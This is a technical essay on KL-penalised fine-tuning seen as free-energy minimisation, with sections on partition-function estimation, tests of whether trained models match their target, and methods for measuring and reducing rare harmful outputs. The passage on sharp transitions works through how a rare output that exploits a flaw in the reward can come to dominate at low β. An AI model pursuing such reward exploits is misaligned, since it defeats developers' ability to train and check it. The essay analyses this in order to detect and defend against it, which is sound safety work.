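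The translation to KL-penalised training is exact:

| Physics | KL-penalised training | Four-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −r(x,y) | 0, −0.5, −1, −1 |
| Temperature | β | 0.25 |
| Base measure | π_ref | 0.70, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Boltzmann distribution | π* | 0.133, 0.350, 0.414, 0.103 |
| Partition function | Z | 5.277 |
| Average energy | minus the target's average reward | −0.692 |
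| Free energy | −β log Z | −0.416 |

Fine-tuning minimises E[−r] + β KL(π‖π_ref), which is −J(π), over models π. In textbooks, free energy is E − TS, where E is the average energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. If the reference model gave N outputs equal probability, the KL would be log N − S. With −r as the energy and β as the temperature, the two expressions would then differ only by the constant β log N.

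The base measure corresponds in physics to the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Of two states with the same energy, the one with more arrangements is more likely, and this advantage matters more as the temperature rises. Each answer therefore has its own free energy, −r(x,y) − β log π_ref(y|x), and the target favours answers with the lowest values. In the example, the free energy is 0.089 for A, −0.153 for B, −0.195 for C and 0.151 for D. D has the same reward as C but the highest free energy of the four, because it is less likely under π_ref. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, call a model of this kind, which adds an energy to an existing distribution, a residual energy-based model.

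The temperature β differs from the sampling temperature that users of language models adjust. Lowering β increases only the influence of the reward, while lowering the sampling temperature sharpens all of a model's preferences, including those it had before fine-tuning.

The free-energy interpretation also predates language models. Theodorou and Todorov described the duality between free energy and relative entropy in control theory in 2012. Ortega and Braun (2013) used it as a theory of bounded rationality, in which a decision-maker weighs utility against the information processing needed to depart from a default behaviour. Levine's 2018 tutorial presents reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference in the same mathematical form.

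### The slope and curvature of log Z

Write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the reference model and a larger λ gives the reward more influence. Differentiating log Z gives

d log Z/dλ = Σ π_ref(y|x) r(x,y) exp(λr(x,y)) / Z = E_λ[r]

where E_λ is the average under the target for that λ. The slope of log Z is the target's average reward. Differentiating again gives E_λ[r²] − E_λ[r]², the variance of the reward under the target.

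In the four-answer example, the slope at λ = 4 is 0.692 and the curvature is 0.125. Raising λ to 5 should therefore raise the average reward by roughly 0.125. The exact increase is smaller, 0.109, because the variance shrinks as λ rises.

A variance is never negative, so lowering β never reduces the target's average measured reward. The KL from the reference model equals λE_λ[r] − log Z, and its derivative with respect to λ is λ times the variance. The derivative of the average reward is the variance itself, and dividing it by the derivative of the KL gives 1/λ = β. Along the sequence of targets, each extra nat of KL therefore brings β extra units of reward.

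These formulas also plausibly explain why reward grows with the square root of KL, a pattern that Bai and colleagues observed and the Bayesian reading left unexplained. If the reference model's rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the target's average reward is λσ² above the reference model's and the KL is λ²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL). This match is not strong evidence that training passes through these targets, because almost any smooth path gives a square root close to the reference model, where reward changes linearly with a small step and KL changes quadratically.

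### A path of easier estimates

Since Z = 1 at λ = 0, adding up the slope recovers the normalising constant:

log Z = ∫₀^(1/β) E_λ[r] dλ

Physicists call this thermodynamic integration. In the four-answer example, the average rewards at λ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.175, 0.274, 0.406, 0.554 and 0.692. The area under the straight lines joining these five points is 1.667, and the exact log Z is 1.663.

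A related method estimates the ratio between neighbouring constants:

Z(λ + δ)/Z(λ) = E_λ[exp(δr)]

In the earlier example of normal rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, estimating Z directly takes something like 5 × 10^21 rollouts. Ten steps of size 1 in λ, with 1,000 independent samples at each, would estimate β log Z, whose true value is 5, with a typical error of 0.013. But these samples are hard to get, because they must come from each step's own target, and by the sixth step the target's average reward is already five standard deviations above the reference model's.

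Annealed importance sampling, which Neal introduced in 2001, moves samples along the path instead of drawing new ones:

1. Draw an output from the reference model and give it weight 1.
2. Multiply its weight by exp(δr) and raise λ by δ.
3. Change the output with a Markov chain step that leaves the target for the new λ unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until λ reaches 1/β.

The average weight over many such runs is an unbiased estimate of Z, even if the Markov chain mixes badly. All the improvement over plain averaging comes from the Markov steps in step 3. If they never changed the output, the final weight would be exp(r/β) for the original output, and the method would be plain averaging.

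Good Markov steps are hard to find for text. Dai and Du explain that efficient methods such as Langevin dynamics follow the gradient of the energy, so they need continuous inputs. Text is discrete, so the practical alternative is to regenerate part of an output and accept or reject the result. With 100 values of λ and ten steps at each, a single weighted output requires 1,000 partial generations and as many reward evaluations. Parshakova and colleagues mention more sophisticated Markov chain methods in a footnote, but describe them as typically hard to control and slow to converge.

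Pass-or-fail rewards are a worse problem. All failures have the same reward, so raising λ doesn't move the chain toward failures that are close to a success. If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, a chain that proposes fresh attempts still needs about a million to find a success. Like other Markov chain methods, annealing works better when partial progress raises the reward.

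### Sharp transitions

Suppose one answer has reference probability 10^−6 and reward 1, and every other answer has reward 0. The formula for pass-or-fail rewards gives its target probability:

| β | 1/β | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | 13.8 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.8% |

The two groups of answers are equally likely when the reward advantage divided by β equals the logarithm of the reference model's odds against the rare answer, here 13.8. The reward variance then reaches its maximum, 1/4. Physicists look for a similar peak in heat capacity to detect a phase transition, but a true phase transition needs an infinitely large system, and the curve here is smooth for any fixed reference probability.

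Raising the answer's probability from 10% to 90% always takes an increase of 4.4 in 1/β, however rare the answer is. The corresponding range of β is narrower for rarer answers. It runs from 1.34 to 0.19 for a reference probability of 5%, from 0.086 to 0.062 for 10^−6, and from 0.0228 to 0.0207 for 10^−20. A developer who tries β = 0.1 and then β = 0.01 would skip the whole transition in the last two cases. Values evenly spaced in 1/β are better for locating such transitions.

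Averaging reward over many prompts can hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. Prompts with success rates of 10^−2, 10^−4, 10^−6 and 10^−8 have their midpoints at β = 0.218, 0.109, 0.072 and 0.054, so their average reward would rise fairly steadily as β falls.

The same arithmetic applies to rare bad outputs. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers are correct and score 1, one in a million exploits a flaw and scores 1.2, and the rest score 0. At β = 0.03, the exploit has a target probability of 0.16%, so a sample of 100 outputs from the target would have an 85% chance of containing no exploits. At β = 0.01, the exploit's target probability rises to 99.9%.

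Extrapolating from the slope of the reward curve would not warn developers of the exploit. At β = 0.03, the reward variance is so small that extrapolation predicts a gain of about 0.004 as β falls to 0.01, but the actual gain is 0.2. Resetting the reference model has the same effect as lowering β. With β = 0.1 in every round, exact steps would raise the exploit's probability to 4% after five rounds and 99.9% after ten. These figures assume perfect optimisation, and real training may never sample the exploit. They still suggest that developers should search directly for high-scoring bad outputs, since finding none in a sample at one β is weak evidence that they will be rare at a slightly lower one.

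### Language models as energy-based models

An energy function scores a complete output, while a language model gives probabilities for one token at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between the two and shows that it is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, the recursion for the soft value.

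To see how this works, let q(s,a) be the number that a model computes for token a after text s, before converting these numbers into probabilities. Let V(s) be the logarithm of Σₐ exp(q(s,a)), so that log π(a|s) = q(s,a) − V(s). Now suppose that an output's total score, its negative energy, is a sum of contributions u(s,a) from its tokens. The model and the energy define the same distribution if

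q(s,a) = u(s,a) + V(sa)

with V equal to zero for a finished output. As with soft values, every V except the first cancels along an output, and the first is log Z.

One pass of the network over the text is enough to compute the energy from the model, because it gives both terms of each contribution u(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(sa). Recovering the model from the energy requires computing V(sa), which sums over every possible continuation and is therefore as hard to compute as any soft value.

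The correspondence is between functions, so it guarantees that the right next-token scores exist, but not that anyone can compute them or that a network of reasonable size can represent them. It does counter the objection that language models can't plan ahead because they predict the next token, since the correct score for a token already includes the value of everything that could follow it.

The energy-based view also explains why combining models token by token doesn't give the combined target. The energies of complete outputs can be added. If two models match the targets π₁* and π₂* for two different rewards with the same reference model and β, the target for the sum of the rewards is proportional to π₁*π₂*/π_ref, and neither normalising constant matters. Dividing by π_ref means the reference model counts only once. But multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities at each step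 gives a different distribution. Suppose half of the continuations of a token earn the first reward and the other half earn the second. Both models favour this token, although no continuation earns both rewards.

### Convergence in theory

Some recent papers use this physical picture to explain how trained models behave. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) considers a model that repeatedly turns one text, or state, into another, for example by revising its own answer. In this part of the paper, convergence refers to the revisions, not to training.

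They make two assumptions. The first is that the reward for moving from state f to state g is h(g) − h(f), where h measures quality. The second is that the pretrained model is reversible, so that the odds between moving from f to g and moving back depend only on how common each state is in the data. It follows that the KL-penalised optimum satisfies

log [T(g|f)/T(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

where T is the probability of a move and V is now a potential that depends only on the state. Physicists call this detailed balance. A chain with this property has a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−V), and Tan and Hong bound how fast the chain approaches it.

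The published formula for V contains an error. The reward for a move minus the reward for the reverse move is 2(h(g) − h(f)), and the derivation leaves out the factor of 2. A potential still exists, but the error changes its meaning. With the published V, a state's own quality cancels out of the stationary distribution. With the correct one, a state's long-run probability is proportional to

p_data(s) × exp(h(s)/β) × K(s)

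where p_data is the state's frequency in the data and K(s) is the pretrained model's average of exp(h/β) over the next state. The chain therefore favours good states, but also common ones. At β = 0.25, a state that is better by one unit but 1,000 times rarer would be less probable than its rival if K were equal for both.

Tan and Hong apply the assumption of reversibility to self-correction, where it is also least plausible, since in ordinary writing corrections follow mistakes far more often than they precede them. Their proof that the distance to the stationary distribution never increases is correct, but it holds for every Markov chain with a stationary distribution. Their bound on the time to reach good states assumes that the potential falls by some minimum amount on average at every step until then, which is much of what needs explaining.

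The second half of the paper is about training with pass-or-fail rewards. Tan and Hong study natural gradient flow, an idealised kind of training that measures the size of a step by its effect on the distribution instead of the parameters. At time t the model is the target for

λ(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β

so it passes through the targets for all higher temperatures and reaches the final one only in the limit. Early in training λ(t) is close to t, whatever β is. With β = 0.01, for example, a run that stops at t = 5 ends at the target for β = 0.2. How long a run lasts can therefore matter more than its nominal β.

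Along this path, the proportions among correct answers and among wrong answers never change, so the forward KL to the final target depends only on the current success rate and the target's. Ordinary gradient ascent does not preserve these proportions, as in the four-answer example, where D nearly disappeared. Tan and Hong also derive a relation between accuracy and entropy that others have observed in training. But they set the target's accuracy to exactly 1, which makes one term of their derivation infinite. With a positive β, the target can reach that accuracy only if the starting model already always succeeds. They support the theory with other groups' reports rather than their own experiments.

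### Eliciting and creating capabilities

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, apply free energy to the debate about what fine-tuning does. They argue that it is wrong to distinguish supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning by calling the first imitation and the second discovery, as people often do. A supervised dataset can contain solutions found by search or written by a stronger model, while reinforcement learning that stays close to a reference model may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

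They ask instead whether training stays within a model's accessible support, the behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training that makes such behaviours more reliable elicits a capability, and training that extends the set creates one. They describe four cases:

- The model already produces the behaviour often, and demonstrations cover it well.
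- The behaviour is rare but appears if one samples enough outputs.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, meaning that it needs a series of unlikely intermediate steps.
- The behaviour has no probability under the model at all.

A sudden improvement on a benchmark can belong to the second case, because the sharp transition described above requires no new behaviour. Li and Liu therefore propose checking whether the original model succeeds when given many more attempts. They also say that a fair comparison would be between reinforcement learning and supervised training on samples selected by a verifier, not on ordinary demonstrations. Following this advice would prevent many overstated claims in both directions.

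The free-energy formula explains less about the difference between elicitation and creation than Li and Liu suggest. For supervised fine-tuning, they define the energy as −β log(p_demo/p₀), where p_demo is the distribution of demonstrations and p₀ is the original model. But any distribution can be written in this way as a reweighting of p₀, as long as p₀ gives some probability to everything that distribution does. The formula therefore cannot separate elicitation from creation, and the distinction rests entirely on accessible support.

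That set depends on the number of samples drawn. An answer with probability 10^−6 is inaccessible to someone who draws 1,000 samples but easily accessible to someone who draws ten million. Li and Liu accept this and say their concept has no unique estimator, so two researchers could classify the same result differently without either making a mistake.

The free energy of complete outputs also doesn't measure barriers. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. The whole solution has probability 10^−20, and the target doesn't distinguish it from any other output that rare. Yet a search that could check each step would find it in about 1,000 attempts. In physics, too, equilibrium free energies determine which states a system is most likely to end up in, but not how fast it gets there. Li and Liu acknowledge that local reweighting is no longer a sufficient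 explanation at this point. Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

### A test with a computable target

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) tests the formula on tasks with very few outcomes. In one task, a model with 9 billion parameters chooses which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it chooses among twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. Only seven or four choices are permitted from each state, so Z is a sum of seven or four terms. A parser assigns each response to one choice, and all responses with the same choice earn the same reward. These responses can be grouped because the optimum leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

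Song and Zhu trained for eight rounds with β = 0.375, resetting the reference model each time, and drew 4,096 samples per state after every round. Exact steps would have raised 1/β to 8/0.375, or 21.3. To find how far training really went, they used an identity for the targets at two values of λ:

KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) = (λ₁ − λ₂)(E₁[r] − E₂[r])

Z cancels, so the difference in λ can be estimated from the measured distributions and rewards alone. Between the reference model and the target in the four-answer example, both sides are about 2.07. Training had moved 1/β only about a third as far as exact steps would have, to roughly 7.0 in the first task and 6.2 in the second. The shortfall nearly vanished when β was at least 1.5, or when β stayed at 0.375 and the product of the learning rate and the number of steps per round was eight times as large. Both results suggest that too little training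 per round caused the shortfall.

With this single correction for each task, the target's formula predicted the changes in choice probabilities using only the original model. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 for the safety task and 0.89 for the physics task. The predictions are informative but leave much of the variation unexplained, especially for the safety task.

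Song and Zhu's main claim is that training organises choices around a potential, as in detailed balance. They estimated the potential without using the rewards and found that it accounted better for the direction of moves as training went on. The reference model need not be reversible, because any asymmetry in it matters less as β falls, but the rewards must depend mainly on the destination. When Song and Zhu added rewards for particular moves, average reward still rose, but with the largest addition the correlation between the potential and the odds of opposite moves ended at 0.46 instead of 0.78. The theory predicts both the strong correlation without these added rewards and the weaker one with them, so the results are good evidence for the mechanism.

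Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the average reward and concentrated the choices, but did not strengthen the potential. This is consistent with sampling temperature and β being different quantities.

The experiment differs greatly from ordinary text generation because Song and Zhu defined the states and rewards in advance and responses had at most 32 tokens. The study shows that the formula can approximately describe training when the outcomes are few and easy to sample. It does not test cases where good outputs are rare, which is when Z is hard to estimate.

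### Where the analogy fails

A physical system left in contact with its surroundings usually settles into the Boltzmann distribution. Training has no comparable tendency to reach π*, even with exact gradients. Song and Zhu cite work by Park and colleagues in which clipping reduced a model's entropy even though the rewards were random. If random rewards have the same average for every output, the target is the reference model, so minimizing the free energy would leave the model unchanged.

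A single effective temperature, like the one Song and Zhu fitted, can describe a run that stopped early only if training moved the model through the target distributions for successive temperatures. No temperature describes the gradient ascent run that nearly eliminated D, because the target keeps D at a quarter of C's probability at every temperature.

Reward also lacks the fixed units of physical energy. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the target unchanged but multiplies the free energy by ten. Adding 5 to every reward also leaves the target unchanged but lowers the free energy by 5. A β of 0.1 therefore has no meaning without the scale of the reward, and free energies from two reward models are not comparable. This matters in practice when a developer adds a reward for helpfulness to one for safety. As Dai and Du point out, separately trained energies have no common scale,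 so someone has to choose their weights. Each weight acts as an inverse temperature for its own reward.

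## Measuring the distance from the target

Developers usually monitor a training run by plotting the average reward and the KL from the reference model. Both are averages over the trained model's own outputs, so neither contains any information about an answer that the model has stopped giving. Suppose that, in the four-answer example, training reduces the probability of D, one of the two correct answers, to one in a million and leaves the other three answers in the same proportions as in the target. The model then has an expected reward of 0.657 and a KL from the reference model of 1.07 nats, compared with 0.692 and 1.11 for the target. The two would look almost the same on a chart.

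Combining the two averages into the penalised objective helps only a little. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), so when models are compared on the same prompts, a higher value means a lower reverse KL to the target. But a developer who doesn't know Z can't tell whether this model's value of 0.389 is close to the maximum of 0.416. Even the exact reverse KL is only 0.11 nats here, while the forward KL, which penalises missing answers more heavily, is 1.10 nats.

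Sampling also makes the KL divergence from the reference model harder to measure. The usual estimate averages the log-ratios of sampled outputs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is. In the example, an estimate from a single output sampled from the target is negative whenever that output is A, which happens 13% of the time.

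Amini and colleagues propose sampling the text as before but computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, then adding these up. This estimate has the same average and never a higher variance. In the two-token version of the example, it halves the standard deviation of a one-output estimate, from 1.42 to 0.71 nats. They also found it the most stable estimate for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

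### The residual test

A cheap test of the match itself uses the target's formula directly. For each output to a prompt, compute the residual

u(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

If the model equals the target, u equals β log Z for every output, by the equation behind the regression losses. Conversely, if u is the same for every output, the model must equal the target, because its probabilities sum to one. Zhang proves the corresponding result for KLPO, which uses the model that generated the rollouts as the reference and has a whole-output loss proportional to the variance of u.

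| Answer | Target probability | Residual | Probability in the model that lost D | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3% | 0.416 | 14.8% | 0.389 |
| B | 35.0% | 0.416 | 39.0% | 0.389 |
| C | 41.4% | 0.416 | 46.2% | 0.389 |
| D | 10.3% | 0.416 | 0.0001% | 3.303 |

Dividing the difference between two residuals by β gives the logarithm of the factor by which the model's odds are wrong. For D and C the logarithm is 11.7, so the model's odds of D against C are too low by a factor of about 115,000.

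The result depends on where the test outputs come from. If a developer draws 1,000 outputs from the trained model, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them is D. Every residual is then 0.389, and the model passes perfectly. A thousand outputs from the reference model would include about ten D's, which would reveal the problem. Outputs from older checkpoints, other models or people also work, as they do for the regression losses. The test will still miss an answer that is rare under all of these sources.

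Equal residuals on a limited set of outputs show only that the model assigns the correct relative probabilities to the outputs in that set. For long texts, any set a developer can collect has a negligible share of the total probability, so finding unequal residuals is much more informative than finding equal ones.

The test is simpler with pass-or-fail rewards because all correct outputs to a prompt should have the same log-ratio, whatever the value of β. If one correct proof has a log-ratio of 3 and another has −4, training has distorted their relative odds by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. When rewards vary and the effective β is uncertain, perhaps because training reset its reference model or stopped early, the developer can plot log-ratios against rewards for outputs to the same prompt. If the model matched the target for some β, the points would lie on a straight line with slope 1/β.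 Points scattered away from a line therefore show that the model doesn't match the target for any β.

Both probabilities should come from the same software. A consistent discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token between two programs adds up to 5 nats over 5,000 tokens, which could look like a serious failure.

### Bounds on log Z from both sides

Averaging the residual over two different distributions gives both divergences:

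E_π[u] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

E_target[u] = β log Z + β KL(π*‖π)

For the model that lost D, the first average is 0.389 and the second is 0.690. The true value, 0.416, lies between them. Computing the second average requires outputs from the target, and separating the two divergences requires knowing log Z.

Zhao and colleagues estimate log Z with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which extends K partial outputs (particles) in parallel and resamples them. The estimate Ẑ is unbiased, so the average of log Ẑ over many runs is a lower bound on log Z. The bound gets tighter as K grows.

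For the upper bound they run the sampler differently. They place one exact sample from the target among the K particles and guarantee that it survives every resampling step, while the other K − 1 particles evolve as usual. Write Q for the distribution of ordinary runs and S for the distribution of these modified runs. Their proof rests on the fact that Ẑ/Z equals the probability of a run under S divided by its probability under Q, which implies

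E_Q[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(Q‖S)

E_S[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(S‖Q)

The exact sample is necessary because ordinary runs may all miss some good outputs, which could make Z much larger than any run's estimate. If those outputs account for most of Z, a sample from the target is likely to be one of them.

For the earlier prompt with a 1% success rate and β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.54. With 16 outputs from the reference model and no resampling, the lower bound is 0.11. Replacing one of the 16 with an exact target sample gives an upper bound of 0.73. With 1,000 outputs, the two bounds are about 0.01 apart. The bounds hold for averages over repeated runs, so the estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value.

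The gap between the bounds on log Z also limits how far the sampler's own output is from the target. Zhao and colleagues show that the forward and reverse KL for the one output the sampler returns add up to no more than this gap. For 16 outputs the limit is 6.2 nats, which is too loose to show that the output is close to the target.

The main obstacle is getting exact samples from the target. Rejection sampling provides them when the reference model produces good outputs often enough. For infilling, text that the model generates itself provides them. Zhao and colleagues take this method from bidirectional Monte Carlo, and it works whenever the target conditions on something the model can generate. For an ordinary reward, the method amounts to rejection sampling. When Zhao and colleagues raised the weights of one target to the tenth power, they had no exact samples, and they give only an example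 of the generated text.

Without an exact sample, a developer has only the lower bound on log Z. This gives a lower bound on the reverse KL, with which the developer can show that a model is far from the target but not that it is close. If the maximum reward is known, it gives an upper bound on the reverse KL, because β log Z cannot exceed the maximum reward, but this bound is usually loose. For the model that lost D, the upper bound is 2.4 nats, while the true value is 0.11 nats.

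### Measured gaps in trained models

Zhao and colleagues used these tools to obtain the KL figures in their comparison of guided generation with PPO and DPG. They used TinyStories (33 million parameters) for the toxic stories and infilling, and GPT2-Medium (about 350 million) for the reviews.

On toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence it minimises (reverse KL for PPO, forward KL for DPG). On reviews, DPG did better on both, but PPO's reverse KL has a reported uncertainty of ±0.31, about the size of the difference between the two methods. On infilling, the gap between the methods is far larger than the uncertainties. PPO's forward KL of 14.1 nats means that a sample from the target is, in geometric mean, about 1.3 million times less likely under the PPO model than under the target. For DPG, at 4.9 nats, the factor is about 130.

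DPG also had a lower reverse KL than PPO on infilling, even though PPO minimises reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues attribute DPG's result to its use of exact samples from the target distribution, whereas PPO learned only from its own outputs. Finding good outputs probably mattered more on this task than the choice of divergence.

Nobody seems to have published comparable two-sided measurements for a current large model trained on ordinary long outputs. Song and Zhu compared a 9-billion-parameter model with its target, but the model had only four or seven permitted choices in each state. At typical settings, the bounds can require a prohibitive number of samples, because the samples must include the outputs that contribute most to Z.

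For some prompts, however, the distance can be estimated. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the reference model succeeds more than once in a thousand attempts, a developer can estimate the success rate by counting and calculate Z from it. If β is also small, keeping only the correct outputs gives nearly exact samples from the target. A few thousand rollouts per prompt would then be enough to estimate both divergences. These prompts exclude the hardest problems, where missing answers are most likely.

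### Behavioural signs

Most developers rely on signs that don't require computing Z, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a pass-or-fail reward, the target's success rate on a prompt is never below the reference model's, so the target should do at least as well for every k. If the reference model overtakes the trained model at large k, as it did by k = 16 in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment with GRPO, the trained model doesn't match the target for any value of β.

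This comparison needs many attempts, because a model with a 1% success rate fails all 256 attempts 8% of the time. The comparison also can't detect lost variety among correct answers, because a model that always gives the correct answer C solves the problem on every attempt.

Counting distinct correct answers covers that case, but the count should be compared with that of the reference model's correct answers, not with some ideal amount of variety. In the pass-or-fail version of the example, D should make up a fifth of the correct outputs, so 20 correct outputs from the target would include D 99% of the time. Getting 20 correct outputs from the reference model takes about 400 attempts. For real text, someone must also decide when two answers are different. If proofs that differ only in their variable names count as distinct, a model that always gives the same argument can look varied.

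Output entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's outputs, is easy to track but difficult to interpret. In the four-answer example, it is 0.77 nats for the reference model, 1.24 for the target and 1.01 for the model that lost D. Entropy rose during training even though the model lost an answer, and a developer could mistake that rise for an increase in variety. A fall in entropy is equally uninformative when the target is narrower than the reference model.

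Entropy is more useful when theory predicts its value. For example, the target under purely random rewards is still the reference model, so entropy should not change. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that training on random rewards with a broad set of prompts raised entropy and damaged the model's abilities, which means these runs moved away from the target.

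All three signs can look healthy in a model that has learned nothing, because a model stuck at its starting point keeps all its variety and entropy, and its KL from the reference model is zero. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5%, learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it, although with a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1, the target would produce the quotation 99% of the time.

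Extreme log-ratios can show that a model has departed from the target, even without reward scores. If rewards span a range R, the log-ratios of two outputs to the same prompt can differ by at most R/β under the target. In the example this limit is 4 nats. C and D differ by 11.7 nats in the model that lost D, so that model cannot be the target. But the developer can detect this only if D is in the test set, and at β = 0.001 the limit would be 1,000 nats, which hardly any pair would exceed.

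### Estimating the probability of rare bad outputs

A very small reverse KL doesn't rule out large relative errors in the probabilities of rare outputs. Suppose that the target gives some harmful output a probability of one in a billion, the trained model gives it one in a thousand, and all other outputs have the right probabilities relative to each other. The reverse KL is only 0.013 nats. A developer who cares about such outputs has to measure their probability separately.

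Plain sampling is reliable, but it takes many outputs to show that failures are rare. If n outputs contain no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion outputs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether other methods could do better with 65,536 runs of the model. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on over four billion random inputs and kept tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

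One group of methods uses importance sampling. Let p(x) be the original distribution of inputs and s(x) the score that the model gives the token in question. Their Metropolis–Hastings method samples inputs from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T)

and corrects the count of successes with importance weights. This has the same form as the KL target, with s as the reward and the temperature T in place of β, but over inputs instead of outputs. A simpler version changes the probability of each input token independently. It did better on the smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings version did better on the larger ones.

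Another approach, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability of the token without searching for bad inputs. It records the network's internal activations just before the output layer and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

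Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods based on activations, because importance sampling fails when bad inputs are too hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random makes the probability of that hash easy to estimate.

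Their scoring rule is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this rule with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

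They also propose a new estimator, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies and perturbs them, and raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold, so eight steps with a 10% pass rate would give 10^−8. This estimate is accurate only if the distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations is correct far into its tail.

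When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

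These experiments are very different from the failures that developers worry about. The models are tiny, Wu and Hilton drew every input token independently, and the bad behaviour is a single token that a filter could block. The randomness also comes from the input, whereas a deployed model can produce a rare bad output to an ordinary prompt through sampling.

### Reducing the probability of rare bad outputs

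Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, so progress stalls as training makes such outputs rarer. The penalised objective also provides little incentive to reduce their probability further, since removing an output with probability one in a million rarely changes the objective noticeably.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. They train a second language model to find low-reward outputs by approximating

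σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−κ r(x,y))

where κ sets how strongly σ favours bad outputs. This is the KL target for the reward −r, with the current model as the reference. They train the second model with forward KL so that it covers many kinds of bad output. The main model then follows the usual policy gradient minus an extra term,

α E_σ[∇log π(y|x)]

which lowers the probability of the outputs found, with α setting the strength. The setting of κ matters. If the main model has already reached π* and κ equals 1/β, the two exponentials cancel and σ is just the original reference model, so finding anything worse than its typical outputs requires a larger κ.

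In a toy experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so the total probability of offensive words could be calculated exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly, but it then levelled off. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Larger experiments used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model writing up to 100. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, chosen so that most outputs below it were egregious. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the penalised objective and the frequency of bad outputs, although it made only half as many updates to the main model because the second model used half the samples. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt,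 but the test covered only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depended on training close to convergence, which Zhao and colleagues achieved with strong KL penalties. With weaker penalties, it fell well behind standard methods that made twice as many passes through the data. They also expect the search to become harder when the original model is already well behaved, because the second model has few bad examples to learn from. The second model would also be dangerous if stolen, because it is trained to produce harmful text.

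The same reward model also guides the search and defines which outputs count as bad, so harmful outputs that it scores too highly are neither searched for nor counted. The paper is motivated by one-in-a-million failures, but its Llama evaluation used 10,000 outputs per trained model. That sample can show that bad outputs have become less common, but it is too small to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a million.
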